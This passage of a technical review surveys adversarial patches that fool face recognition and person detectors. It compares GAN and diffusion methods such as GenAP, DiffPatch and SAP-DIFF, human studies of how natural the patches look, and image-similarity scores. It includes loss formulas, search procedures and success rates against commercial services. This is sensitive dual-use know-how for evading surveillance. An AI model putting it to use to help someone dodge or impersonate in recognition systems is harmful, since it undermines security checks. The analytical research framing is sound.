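| Victim model | Dodging, pixels | Dodging, GenAP | Impersonation, pasted | Impersonation, pixels | Impersonation, GenAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
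| ArcFace (surrogate) | 100% | 99.8% | 47.3% | 100% | 100% |
| CosFace | 29.8% | 61.0% | 37.0% | 49.8% | 58.3% |
| FaceNet | 70.5% | 93.8% | 30.0% | 34.3% | 46.3% |
| Face++ | 16.3% | 79.8% | 24.3% | 25.3% | 34.3% |
| Aliyun | 73.5% | 99.0% | 9.0% | 7.5% | 17.0% |

The impersonation results are the better evidence for GenAP because the baseline is the stronger version of the pixel method, which starts from the target's face. GenAP beats it by about 9 to 12 percentage points on every unseen model. It also does better than pasting the target's features, so the search improves on copying alone.

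The gains in dodging are larger but harder to interpret. According to the appendix, the pixel method had no effective limit on pixel changes in the dodging tests, although the team had found in impersonation tests that large changes hurt transfer. A limit might have made the pixel method more competitive. The team also reports no control in which the frames show part of a random generated face. Such frames alone might dodge Aliyun, given how often it failed.

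GenAP doesn't outperform the pixel method with every surrogate. For impersonation with eyeglass frames made on FaceNet, the pixel method transferred better than GenAP to CosFace (33% against 25%) and Face++ (17% against 13%) on the same photographs. It also fooled FaceNet itself more often (98% against 90%).

Transfer depended on what the generator had learned. With a StyleGAN2 trained on pictures of cars, the frames fooled ArcFace 98.5% of the time but CosFace only 9.5% of the time, far less than with free pixels. With a StyleGAN2 that had random weights, they fooled ArcFace 26% of the time and CosFace 1%. Restricting the search therefore prevents overfitting only if the patterns that remain affect the surrogate and the victim similarly, which in this case means faces.

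*TRAP*, the 2026 attack on robot-control models, generates its patch with an untrained network for a different purpose. Such a network can bias the patch towards smooth patterns, but because it hasn't learned from real objects, it can't make the patch realistic or provide the shared features that helped GenAP.

GenAP does little to disguise the patch. An eyeglass frame filled with parts of someone else's eyebrows and skin is unlikely to pass for ordinary eyewear, and the team measured how well the patches transfer to other models, not how they look. In a small physical test, one volunteer wore printed frames for three targets, and the team reported similarity scores but not success rates. On CosFace, GenAP's frames made him more similar to all three targets than the pixel method's frames did. On FaceNet, they made a clear difference for only one target.

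Outside face recognition, the advantage depends on the patch's size. When patches covered about 7% of an ImageNet picture, those found by searching BigGAN's latent space fooled the surrogate 11% of the time, compared with 90% for patches whose pixels were optimised freely. Patches from either method transferred to other models at most about 2% of the time. On tiny CIFAR-10 pictures, generated patches covering a quarter of the picture transferred to the classifier VGG16 80% of the time, compared with 40% for freely optimised ones. However, unoptimised pictures of the target class succeeded 32% of the time. When a patch is that large, part of its success comes from the classifier correctly recognising what the patch shows.

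### Where diffusion methods intervene

An attacker can steer a diffusion model by changing its starting noise, which plays the role of a GAN's latent code, but a small change can grow over the following steps until the picture no longer shows what the attacker wanted. Two of the best-known methods for hiding people from detectors therefore work from a partly noised picture.

Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, begin with a patch that Stable Diffusion generates from a text prompt such as "dog". Each round of the search then has four steps:

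1. Add fresh random noise to the patch's latent code P, up to about half of the full noise schedule.
2. Remove the noise in three large steps, guided by the same prompt, to get a new version P'.
3. Paste P' onto people in training pictures and compute the same kind of detection loss that Hu and colleagues used.
4. Trace the loss back through the denoising steps and adjust P.

The fresh noise gives the search a slightly different version of the patch each time, and denoising pulls that version back towards a plausible dog. Lin and colleagues found that with less than about 30% of the noise schedule, the results resembled those of earlier methods that adjust a latent code directly. With more than about 70%, the gradient faded and P had little influence on the result. Dropping the prompt after the first picture left the attack about as strong, but the patch no longer looked natural.

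*DiffPatch* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), also known as BadPatch, starts from a picture that the attacker supplies. It runs the diffusion process backwards to find the half-noised code that would lead to this picture. Small errors normally accumulate in this process, so the method adjusts the model's response to an empty prompt at each step until the model reproduces the picture almost perfectly. It then searches for a change δ to add to the half-noised code, keeping every element of δ between −0.5 and 0.5.

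This limit works like τ in the GAN search, but it keeps the code close to one chosen picture rather than to typical codes. Starting from pure noise instead of the halfway point made the patch lose more of its original content.

DiffPatch can also make patches that aren't square. A mask marks the outline of an object, such as a cartoon cat. The method fills the area outside the outline with a plain colour and lets the search change only the object.

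To save memory, DiffPatch doesn't trace the gradient through the denoising network. It approximates each step by a constant factor, and the factors largely cancel:

√(1/a₁) * √(a₁/a₂) * ... * √(aₕ₋₁/aₕ) = √(1/aₕ)

Here h is the halfway step, and a is the share of the picture that remains, as in the earlier noise formula. The search therefore takes the change that would improve the finished picture's code, scales it by a constant, and applies it to the half-noised code. This approximation is crude, but judging by the results, it seems to work well enough.

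### Do diffusion models make stronger patches?

Lin and colleagues' patches beat those of Hu and colleagues on all six detectors in their comparison when each patch was tested on the detector it was made for. The difference in mAP ranged from 0.2 points on YOLOv4-tiny to 8 points on YOLOv4.

Using a diffusion model instead of a GAN did not improve transfer between detectors. Average mAP over nine detectors was 38.4% with the diffusion patch made for YOLOv4-tiny and 37.0% with the corresponding GAN patch. YOLOv4 scored 68.9% with the diffusion patch and 63.6% with an unoptimised patch, so the attack did not transfer even to a closely related detector. Training one patch on all nine detectors lowered the average to 32.4%, but an undisguised patch trained only on YOLOv2 lowered it to 19.9%.

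The DiffPatch experiments compare the GAN and diffusion patches more independently. The table gives the share of successful attacks, so higher numbers are better for the attacker. All the optimised patches were trained on YOLOv4-tiny. The averages over ten other detectors are calculated from the published results.

| Patch | YOLOv4-tiny | Ten other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 30.0% | 17.7% |
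| DiffPatch's reference picture, unmodified | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| DAP (direct pixel changes) | 46.0% | 31.5% |
| Diffusion to Confusion | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Hu and colleagues (GAN) | 78.9% | 36.3% |
| DiffPatch | 79.1% | 38.1% |
| T-SEA (undisguised, designed for transfer) | 56.8% | 44.1% |

In this test, the 2021 GAN patch did slightly better than Lin and colleagues' diffusion patch and almost as well as DiffPatch. DiffPatch also ran its search twice, starting the second run from the first result. Its success rate on YOLOv4-tiny was 75.5% after one run, and the second run made the patch look less like its original subject. DiffPatch's irregular outline is a handicap, though. The team found that even with random noise, square patches disrupted detectors more than irregular ones of the same area.

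The ranking was similar on other image sets. On 1,000 recent photographs from the internet, DiffPatch succeeded 85.8% of the time, the GAN patch 82.1% and Diffusion to Confusion 79.4%. Wang and colleagues also printed nine designs on T-shirts and took 1,131 photographs with 20 participants in places like subway stations and shopping malls. The shirts helped people evade the detector YOLOv5s, but the results don't include shirts made by the other methods.

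Diffusion models clearly give attackers more choice of subject. An attacker can describe the subject in words or supply a picture, whereas BigGAN offers a fixed list of classes. Lin et al. and Hu et al. each surveyed people about how natural their patches look.

### Steering a face patch towards its target

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *SAP-DIFF*, use a diffusion model to create an impersonation patch shaped like a face mask. They convert photographs of the attacker and the target into slightly noised codes and mix these to get the first version of the patch. After each denoising step, they evaluate the patch and adjust its code.

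The loss has three parts. One weakens the link between the patch and the attacker's own features inside the diffusion model. Another compares the features of the patched face with the target's in the victim model. The third, the directional loss, is

L_dir = 1 − cos(p − p₀, code of target − code of attacker)

It is 0 when the patch's code has moved exactly in the direction from the attacker's face to the target's, and 1 when it has moved at right angles to that direction. Removing this part reduced success on ArcFace from 98% to 55% and raised the average number of queries from 25 to 187.

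With all three parts, SAP-DIFF succeeded in 93% to 98% of attempts on ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet, with an average of 11 to 54 queries. The paper compares this with 47% to 66% for GenAP, but those figures match GenAP's published results for eyeglass frames, which cover a different part of the face and were made without querying the victim model. Shape probably isn't the main reason for the gap, since GenAP did no better overall with a respirator-shaped patch.

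The attacker's access to the victim model matters more. SAP-DIFF describes its attack as black-box, relying only on the victim's output features. But the algorithm uses the gradient of the whole loss, including the part that passes through the victim model, and the method description doesn't explain how an attacker would obtain that gradient from queries. If the gradient comes from the victim's parameters, the attack is white-box, and its results should be compared with GenAP's white-box results of 90% to 100%. If the attacker estimates it from a few dozen queries, the attack would be remarkably efficient.

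In tests on commercial services, the attack's success depended heavily on which face recognition models were used to make the patch. Patches made on FaceNet alone succeeded 3.5% of the time on Face++, 0% on Aliyun and 6% on iFLYTEK. Wang and colleagues raised these rates to 75.5%, 5.5% and 19.5% by training patches on all three open models together. They suggest that Face++ may resemble the open models. GenAP's frames made on FaceNet had reached 9% to 13% on Face++ and 4% to 6% on Aliyun, so switching to a diffusion model doesn't improve transfer by itself.

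### Is a GAN's latent space too narrow?

Guesmi and colleagues argue that a GAN's latent space is too limited to contain patches that look natural and fool the detector even when a moving person's shirt creases. When they trained GAN patches to withstand noise, rotation and creases, the score on YOLOv3-tiny rose from 23.4% to 29.8% with τ = 1 and from 13.2% to 21.5% with τ = 100. Their method, DAP, changes pixels directly while keeping the patch similar to a chosen picture.

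Their most striking evidence is a test on creased patches. Creases raised YOLOv3-tiny's score from 10.0% to 69.2% with Hu and colleagues' patch, but only from 6.5% to 15.4% with DAP. However, the comparison seems to use Hu and colleagues' published patches, which were not trained on creases, whereas DAP was. The result for GAN patches trained on creases, 21.5% to 29.8%, is much closer to DAP's, assuming similar test conditions. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from training on creases rather than from the latent space.

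For five of the seven transformations Hu and colleagues tested, training a patch with the transformation made it slightly worse, when it should have helped the patch survive. With creases, for example, the detector scored 15.0% against a patch trained with them and 12.8% against one trained without them. A narrow latent space, which they also suspected, doesn't explain this result well, because both patches came from the same generator. The search failed to find a code that copes better with creases, even though one existed.

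The size of the space also depends on which codes the attacker searches. StyleGAN2 converts its random input code into a second code that controls the network's layers, and an attacker can give each layer its own version. In GenAP's white-box tests on ArcFace, attacks succeeded 42% of the time when they searched the input codes, 96% when they searched the second kind, and 100% when they searched separate codes for each layer. These results support the complaint about the simplest latent spaces, such as the one Hu and colleagues searched in BigGAN, but they also show that attackers can get more freedom while still using a GAN.

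Diffusion models can draw a far wider range of pictures than GANs, but their patches are little or no stronger than the 2021 GAN patch, which suggests that narrowness is not the main obstacle. In the DiffPatch comparison, DAP was weaker than all three generative methods even though it could change any pixel. That test used flat patches, so DAP's training on creases did not help. A test on creased fabric, with every method trained for it, would address the objection more directly, but none of these papers includes one.

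## Do people notice these patches?

Pretrained generators can draw convincing dogs and cats, but whether the pictures work as a disguise depends on how people react to them. Authors who call a patch stealthy may be making any of four claims, each of which answers a different question:

- Does the patch look natural?
- Did an algorithm generate it?
- Is there a patch in the picture at all?
- Would a bystander do anything about it?

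The answers can differ for the same patch. For example, someone may notice an odd T-shirt but think nothing more of it. Researchers have used surveys to study the first three questions, but none of the surveys compared here covers the fourth, which matters most to someone who wears a patch past a guard.

Most of the surveys test methods that place patches on faces, photographs or clothes. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) later tested a diffusion method, trained on pictures of cats, on two groups of 30 people.

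| Study | People | What they saw | What they were asked | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues | 301 | Flat pictures of eyeglass frames | Real or generated? | Real designs, 2016 frames |
| Luo and colleagues | 102 | Photographs, most with a patch | Is there a synthetic patch? | Untouched photographs, two older patches |
| Bai and colleagues | 103 | The same four kinds of photograph | How natural, from 1 to 4? | The same |
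| Hu and colleagues | 24 and 24 | Patches alone | Which look natural? | Undisguised patches; real pictures |
| Lin and colleagues | 114 | Patches alone | Natural or unnatural? | Older patches, real pictures |
| Chen and colleagues | 30 and 30 | Patches alone | How natural, out of 100? | Older patches; cat photographs |
| *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* | 126 | Simulated cars | How natural, from 1 to 5? | Clean and harmlessly painted cars |

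Apart from the car benchmark, each team was testing its own method and chose which rival patches to include.

### Telling generated glasses from real designs

Sharif and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States, aged 18 to 73, through an online service and told them that the team was developing an algorithm for designing eyeglass patterns. Each participant saw 30 eyeglass frames in random order and labelled each one as real or algorithmically generated. Half were real designs from the collection used in pretraining, and half came from attacks. All the frames had the same outline and differed only in colouring.

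The pictures were flat drawings, which can look artificial even when the design is genuine. The team therefore didn't expect people to call every real design real, and looked instead at how the shares differed:

| Frames | Labelled real |
|---|---|
| Real designs | 61% |
| AGN, digital, dodging for one wearer | 52% |
| AGN, all digital frames for one wearer | 49% |
| AGN, frames for the physical tests | 45% |
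| AGN, digital, also fooling a detector of attacks | 43% |
| AGN, universal dodging | 38% |
| 2016 method, frames for the physical tests | 34% |
| 2016 method, digital | 31% |
| 2016 method, digital, pixel changes capped | 30% |

Over all AGN frames together, the share was 47%. The paper compares groups by their odds ratio. The odds of an answer are its share divided by the share of the other answer, so the rounded figures give

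odds for real designs = 0.61 / 0.39 = 1.56

odds for AGN frames = 0.47 / 0.53 = 0.89

odds ratio = 1.56 / 0.89 = 1.76

The published odds ratio is 1.71. Rounding can explain why this differs from the ratio calculated from 61% and 47%, because shares that round to those figures can produce any ratio from 1.69 to 1.84. Real designs were about 1.3 times as likely to be labelled real, since 61% is 1.3 times 47%. The paper says they were 1.71 times as likely, which confuses odds with probabilities.

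These shares also show that the task was hard. In a set with equal numbers of real designs and AGN frames, people would label about 57% of the pictures correctly (the average of 61% and 53%), compared with 50% by guessing. With digital frames from the 2016 method instead, they would label about 65% correctly. People recognised AGN frames less easily than the older frames, but they often misjudged the older ones too.

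Frames made for harder attacks looked less real. Universal glasses, which have to work for many wearers, lost most of the realism gained by using the generator. People labelled them real 38% of the time, compared with 52% for dodging glasses made for one wearer. When frames also had to fool a detector of adversarial images, the share fell from 49% to 43%. The difference between digital frames and those for the physical tests was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). This pattern is to be expected, because each extra requirement leaves the generator fewer designs that resemble the collection.

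Some AGN frames did much better than average. People labelled the most convincing 26% of the digital frames as real more than 60% of the time, which matches the rate for the most convincing half of the real designs. Of the frames used in the physical tests, 14% reached 60%. An attacker could wear only the best designs, but would first have to run a similar survey to find them, because these rankings come from the participants' answers.

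The significance tests treat the answers as independent, but each person gave 30, and some people are probably more inclined than others to call a design fake. The p-values are therefore likely too small. This is unlikely to matter for the 18-point gap between AGNs and the 2016 method in the digital tests, but it might matter for the six-point drop that comes with fooling a detector.

### Finding a patch in a photograph

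Luo and colleagues asked people to look for the patch itself, using a set-up explained in the longer paper by Bai and colleagues. The team prepared 100 pictures, half of which contained its own patches, which imitate the background. The rest had a patch from PS-GAN, a patch made with Brown and colleagues' method, or no patch. Participants chose one of five sets of 20 pictures and marked every picture in which they noticed a synthetic patch. The team collected 102 responses.

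People marked 12.15% of the untouched pictures, so some of the correct answers must have been lucky too. A simple correction assumes that people really see a patch in a share s of the patched pictures and mark the rest as often as they mark untouched ones:

share marked = s + (1 − s) * 0.1215

For the team's own patches, s = (0.3696 − 0.1215) / (1 − 0.1215) = 0.28.

| Picture | Marked | Seen, after correction |
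|---|---|---|
| No patch | 12.15% | – |
| Luo and colleagues' patch | 36.96% | 28% |
| PS-GAN patch | 89.90% | 89% |
| Brown and colleagues' patch | 93.63% | 93% |

Imitating the background clearly made patches harder to find. Drawing a realistic sticker hardly helped, because participants were looking for any patch and would have been right to mark even a perfect doodle. The survey didn't include pictures with harmless stickers, so it can't show whether people can tell a PS-GAN patch from an ordinary sticker. That comparison would be a fairer test of PS-GAN, whose purpose is to make a visible sticker seem harmless.

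Bai and colleagues say that people notice a patch because its contrast with the background catches the eye and because they can see that something is wrong when its pattern is meaningless. They ran another survey, on appearance, which drew 103 responses. Participants graded pictures in groups of four, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Untouched pictures averaged 3.55, the team's patches 3.08, PS-GAN's 1.91 and Brown and colleagues' 1.55.

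These grades are close to ranks. If everyone had used each grade once per group, the four averages would add up to 10, and they add up to 10.09. Ranks show the order of the pictures but not how far apart they were, so 3.08 means that people usually put the patches second, not that the patches looked almost as natural as untouched photographs. The two surveys agree, as the team points out, but four kinds of picture are too few to show how closely naturalness and detection are related.

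Some features of the detection survey favour the team's own method. Its patches appeared in half of the pictures, alongside rival patches that nearly everyone found. After seeing several obvious squares, a participant may look for more squares and overlook a disguised patch that looks like a faint film. The researchers also prepared the rival patches themselves, though they made the comparison fairer by putting every patch in the same position on a given background. However, the participants knew that there were patches to find, which drivers and guards normally don't, and they still missed the disguised patches in almost two thirds of the pictures.

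### Judging a patch on its own

Surveys of patches designed for clothing showed people the patches alone, not on clothes. Hu and colleagues showed 24 people three of their GAN patches and 12 undisguised patches from earlier papers, and asked them to vote for each one that looked natural. Among the published examples, the GAN patches got votes from 66.7% and 75% of participants, and the undisguised ones from 8.3% and 50%. Another 24 people saw six GAN patches mixed with six real pictures. One of the dog patches got votes from 62.5% of them, and a real photograph of a dog from 100%.

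These groups were small. A score of 62.5% is 15 votes out of 24, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 79%. The gap between the GAN patches and the real dog is still convincing, but the groups are too small to show convincing differences among the GAN patches.

The team also asked ten people to rank five patches made with different limits on the latent code. The patches looked less natural to them as the limit rose and the attack grew stronger. The experiment was small, but it supports the team's argument that attackers have to trade naturalness for attack strength.

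Lin and colleagues asked 114 people whether patches looked natural or unnatural. Of these, 69.29% called the team's diffusion patch natural, compared with 14.03% for a GAN patch by Hu and colleagues and 2.63% for an undisguised patch. These figures correspond to 79, 16 and 3 votes, so each seems to come from a single picture. The paper also gives 0.01% for another older patch and 99.99% for a real picture, which are impossible with 114 voters and presumably stand for 0% and 100%.

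GAN patches scored at least 62.5% in Hu and colleagues' examples but only 14% in Lin and colleagues' paper. The GAN patches in Hu and colleagues' first survey may have benefited from being shown with mostly garish ones, but a GAN patch also did well among real pictures. A likelier cause is that Lin and colleagues first showed participants several examples of patches they considered natural. People who have just seen polished diffusion images may judge a slightly distorted dog more strictly. The two papers may also have used different GAN patches. Jun-Cheng Chen worked on both papers, so the later team at least knew the GAN method well.

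People saw a diffusion patch and a GAN patch made for the same detector and chose the one that looked more natural. On average, 80.8% chose the diffusion patch, ranging from 64% for YOLOv3-tiny and Faster R-CNN to 93% for YOLOv4. This is better evidence than the separate scores because each person judged both patches by the same standard. It supports the view that diffusion models make more natural-looking patches, even though those patches aren't much stronger.

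Chen and colleagues report a "visual subjectivity score" of 87.3% for their cat patches. Participants gave marks out of 100, so this is apparently an average mark, not the share of people who took the patches for real cats, and it isn't comparable with the 69% above. Chen and colleagues conclude that people are less likely to judge the patches malicious, but they asked participants only how natural the pictures looked. The cat patch also lowered YOLOv4-tiny's score less than Hu and colleagues' GAN patch did, to 15.5% compared with 8.7%.

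Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, also used surveys to assess naturalness. Their method searches a GAN's latent space using only the detector's outputs. The patches often became so abstract that the team added a classifier to keep them looking like a chosen kind of object. They suggest that people might not be able to tell such patches from the rest of a shirt or sign. A naturalness survey alone can't establish that, since people might rate a picture of a dog as natural and still notice it on a road sign.

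### The same picture looks different on a car

A small experiment in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* suggests how much a picture's apparent naturalness depends on its setting. The researchers made all 45 possible pairs from ten pictures, including a flower, a bird, a cat and the cartoon character Pikachu. One group of 14 people chose the more natural picture in each pair, and another 14 chose the one that would look more natural attached to a car.

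The first group preferred the flower, the bird and the cat, in that order. The second preferred the cat, the dog and Pikachu, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant. In interviews, participants thinking about cars paid more attention to what a picture meant, while those judging the pictures alone paid more attention to its structure. The surveys of isolated patches could therefore rank designs in the wrong order for clothing, since a convincing photograph of a dog may look stranger on a jacket than a crude cartoon.

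In the main study, 126 people recruited on a campus rated 2,688 images of cars from a driving simulator. Some cars were clean, some had ordinary pictures painted on them, and the rest had one of five adversarial camouflage patterns. None of the five patterns was made with a GAN or diffusion model. The background, light, distance and viewing angle varied between images. Fifteen people rated each image from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) after looking at it for 2.5 seconds while a device tracked their eyes.

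The researchers found most of the attacks unnatural. Stronger attacks generally got lower ratings, but from some viewpoints an attack both looked more natural and worked better. To stop teams from showing people only flattering views, the researchers propose rating each pattern on the same five-point scale from ten standard views, covering two camera heights and five directions.

People disagreed a good deal about what looks natural. On the study's agreement scale, 1 means that everyone gives an image the same rating, and values near 0 mean that two ratings of one image differ about as much as ratings of different images. Agreement was 0.22 at first and 0.34 after the researchers removed the least consistent ratings, which raises agreement almost automatically. The instructions may have contributed to the disagreement, since they asked whether a picture was "natural and beautiful", and a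 car can be ugly without looking suspicious.

The researchers also stuck printed patterns on a toy car, took 504 photographs of it and collected ratings in the same way. They left the comparison with the simulated cars to later work. The photographs show physical patterns rather than simulated ones, but the participants still rated pictures on a screen.

### How many papers test their claim

The benchmark paper lists earlier papers on physical attacks and marks which ones claimed their attacks were natural or stealthy. It reports that 7 of 22 papers before 2020 did, which it gives as 21%, compared with 13 of 26 later ones (50%). But 7 of 22 is 32%, so the increase is smaller than reported. The list also contains 27 later papers, not 26, which makes their share 48%. It records no claim of naturalness for adversarial generative nets, although Sharif and colleagues made inconspicuous glasses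 a main goal and tested them on 301 people. Counting that paper raises the earlier share to 8 of 22, or 36%.

The list records a claim of naturalness for 20 papers. Five of them tested the claim on people, one relied on image scores, and the list gives no test for the other 14. One of the five asked people to recognise an object rather than judge whether it looked natural. The remaining four include the surveys by Hu and colleagues and two user studies in *TnT Attacks!*. The list stops at 2022 and omits some relevant work, such as the study by Luo and colleagues, so it is only a sample.

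### Image scores as substitutes for people

Human studies take time and money, so many papers use software to compare the patched picture with the original. The simplest common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

PSNR = 10 * log₁₀(255² / mean squared change in brightness)

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. A sticker that covers 2% of a picture and changes every pixel there by 100 levels produces a mean squared change of 0.02 * 100² = 200, which gives a PSNR of 25.1. Brightening the whole picture by 14 levels gives almost the same score, but people would see a slightly lighter photograph instead of an obvious sticker.

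SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows in the two pictures. For a window a in one picture and the matching window b in the other,

SSIM = ((2 * m_a * m_b + c₁) / (m_a² + m_b² + c₁)) * ((2 * s_ab + c₂) / (s_a² + s_b² + c₂))

Here m and s² are the mean and variance of brightness in a window, s_ab measures how much the two windows vary together, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The final score is the average over all windows, so a small patch can't lower it much. If a patch covers 2% of the picture and every window inside it scores 0, the picture still scores about 0.98.

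LPIPS compares a trained network's features for the two pictures, so it can tolerate small shifts that change many pixels but not the content. All three scores measure how much the picture has changed from the original. An onlooker in the street has no original to compare with and may only consider whether the scene makes sense.

The car benchmark allows a direct check, because it has human ratings for every image. It reports Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the images under a score with their order in the human ratings:

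correlation = 1 − 6 * Σ d² / (N * (N² − 1))

N is the number of images and d is the difference between an image's two ranks. If people rank four images 1, 2, 3, 4 and the software ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, then Σ d² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A correlation of 1 means people and the software put the images in the same order, and 0 means there is no relation between the two rankings.

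| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.03 |
| E-LPIPS, a variant of LPIPS | 0.15 |
| PSNR | 0.36 |
| SSIM | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50 trained on the ratings | 0.49 |
| DPA, trained on the ratings and eye movements | 0.55 |

If the scores and ratings have roughly bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of 0.46 means that SSIM orders about two out of three pairs of images as people do. LPIPS does barely better than chance, which is poor for a score meant to follow human perception, though the test covers only simulated cars with large patterns. LPIPS might do better with small patches on faces, where Li and colleagues used it for Adv-Inpainting, but checking that would require human ratings of faces.

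DPA is the benchmark team's own network, trained to predict the ratings. For this comparison, the researchers tested it each time on a kind of car it hadn't been trained on, and its predictions agreed only moderately with people's ratings. They also added its predictions to the loss of an existing attack, so that training rewarded a natural look, and asked 11 new participants to rate the results. With a medium weight on the prediction, ratings rose by 19%. A learned score can therefore help an attacker improve a disguise, at least for the attack they tested.

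Other software measures are less direct tests of whether people notice a patch. Bai and colleagues present saliency maps, which predict where people would look. Rival patches show up as bright squares on the maps and the team's own patches mostly don't, but the team shows only a few examples and didn't track anyone's eyes. Lin and colleagues use CLIP, a model that extracts the meaning of an image, to compare a finished patch with the picture it started from. This comparison can show that a patch made from a picture of a dog is still recognisable as a dog, but it doesn't test whether people would notice the patch on a T-shirt.

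The claims of stealth for the ring on the sign's rim, Adv-Inpainting, DiffAttack and Dutta and Zhang's IAP all rely on image scores, so the low correlations in the car benchmark also weaken those claims.

### Would a bystander do anything?

Before reacting to a patch, an observer has to notice it, find it suspicious and decide that acting is worth the trouble. The surveys measure parts of the first two steps. A patch can be easy to notice without seeming suspicious. People found PS-GAN's patches almost every time, but a driver who sees a doodle on a stop sign may ignore it after seeing dozens like it. A patch that imitates the background is harder to see, but someone who does see it could find it more puzzling than a plain sticker.

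A test of the whole sequence would need observers who haven't been warned, a printed patch that someone wears or attaches to a real object, and a task that keeps the observers busy, such as checking tickets. It would also need a comparison with an ordinary object of the same kind, to show whether people reacted to the adversarial pattern or just to a conspicuous pair of glasses. The test would record what the observers did, such as whether they asked the wearer to take the glasses off.

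Survey participants, unlike guards, also face no consequences for reporting a patch that isn't there. Suppose one person in a thousand wears a patch and a guard reacts at the rates Luo and colleagues found. The guard would stop about 330 innocent people for every wearer of a background-matching patch stopped. Even with Brown and colleagues' conspicuous patch, the figure is about 130. No checkpoint could work like that, so the guard would have to become much less suspicious, and would then miss more patches than the survey suggests.

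## Can a patch be hidden without a generative model?

A generative model can help an attacker disguise a patch because it has learned what ordinary objects look like. An attacker can also take a realistic appearance from the background already in the picture, a photograph of a logo, the texture of rust, or a sticker from a shop. Methods that use these sources can hide a patch at least as well as the generative models they have been tested against, but each needs something real to copy.

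### Where the model is sensitive and the eye is not

IAP, a white-box attack by Dutta and Zhang, starts with a square of the original picture and changes it step by step until the victim model gives the attacker's chosen label with 90% confidence or 1,000 steps have passed. The mask contains only zeros and ones, so the method does not blend the patch with the pixels beneath it.

The choice of square depends on two maps. One is Grad-CAM's attention map, which is high where the picture most influences the model's answer. The other estimates how easily a person would notice a change at each pixel:

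sensitivity = 1 / (σ + λ)

σ = √( min(variation from left to right, variation from top to bottom) )

Variation is the standard deviation of neighbouring pixels, and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. People notice changes less in busy textures such as fur or gravel, where σ is high. Because σ is the smaller of the horizontal and vertical variation, it is close to 0 at a straight edge such as the side of a vertical pole, where brightness jumps from left to right but hardly changes from top to bottom. The method therefore treats changes there as easy to notice.

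IAP slides a window over the picture and picks the position with the highest

score = Σ attention / sensitivity = Σ attention * (σ + λ)

Suppose the attention is 0.9 on a dog's smooth nose, where σ is 0.1, and 0.5 on its fur, where σ is 0.3. Ignoring λ, each pixel adds 0.09 to the score on the nose and 0.15 on the fur, so the patch goes on the fur. PS-GAN, which uses attention alone, would place it on the nose.

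### Changing brightness but not colour

The loss has a term for each label and a penalty for visible change:

L = w₁ * CE(target) − w₂ * CE(correct label) + w₃ * D

D = average over the patch of (sensitivity * size of the change)

CE, the cross-entropy, is low when the model gives a label high probability. The penalty D is small for changes in busy areas and large for changes in smooth ones.

Each step then updates every pixel by the rule

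new value = old value * (1 − η * g * (σ + λ))

Here η is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss, averaged over the red, green and blue channels. All three channels therefore change by the same factor. With a factor of 1.1, the colour (200, 100, 50) becomes (220, 110, 55), which is brighter but has the same hue. Dutta and Zhang write that the channels change by the same amount, but adding 20 to each would give (220, 120, 70), a paler colour. Their formula preserves colour better than the equal change they describe, at least until a channel reaches its maximum value. It also keeps black pixels black and hardly changes smooth areas.

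The patch stays hidden mainly because of this update rule. When Dutta and Zhang replaced it with Adam, a standard optimiser, the attack succeeded every time, but SSIM inside the patch fell from 0.97 to 0.13. The penalty D matters much less. Without it, SSIM was 0.943, and the best of the five weights they tried raised it only to 0.946.

### IAP beside a generative baseline

Dutta and Zhang compared IAP with four other attacks, and GDPA was the only one with a generator. They set GDPA's opacity to 0.4. MPGD optimises pixels directly but limits each change to 16 brightness levels. The other two, LaVAN and the method by Brown and colleagues, do not disguise the patch. Every patch covered 14% of the picture, and the attacker had full access to the victim model. The target label was "toaster" for 1,000 ImageNet pictures and one of three people for 470 face photographs.

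| Pictures and victim model | Success: GDPA | Success: MPGD | Success: IAP | SSIM: GDPA | SSIM: MPGD | SSIM: IAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 93.7% | 97.8% | 99.5% | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 89.2% | 96.5% | 99.1% | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet, Swin Tiny | 83.7% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet, Swin Base | 85.1% | 70.5% | 99.4% | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
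| Faces, ResNet-50 | 99.1% | 67.1% | 94.5% | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Faces, VGG16 | 95.7% | 86.9% | 99.4% | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Faces, Swin Tiny | 95.1% | 95.5% | 99.1% | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Faces, Swin Base | 72.4% | 91.2% | 98.2% | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

The SSIM scores cover only the area under the patch, so the untouched part of the picture can't inflate them. LPIPS scores, where lower means more similar, rank the two methods in the same order, at 0.06 to 0.28 for IAP and 0.54 to 0.63 for GDPA. The undisguised patches succeeded 94% to 100% of the time, with SSIM scores of at most 0.01. IAP therefore hid its patches with little or no drop in success rate.

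GDPA is a weak baseline for disguise, however, because its loss doesn't reward matching the background. Even MPGD, which is plain noise with a cap, scored far better on similarity. Dutta and Zhang's results show that a patch can closely match its background without a generator. But they did not run Bai and colleagues' chain of GANs, which was built to imitate the background, so the results don't show that direct optimisation beats a generator trained for the same purpose.

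IAP also depends on a large patch, which covers about nine times as much of the picture as PS-GAN's. On Swin Base, shrinking the patch to 2% of the picture lowered attack success from 99.4% to 72.2% and SSIM from 0.97 to 0.64. With less area, each pixel has to change more, so a small IAP patch is weaker and easier to see.

### People and printers

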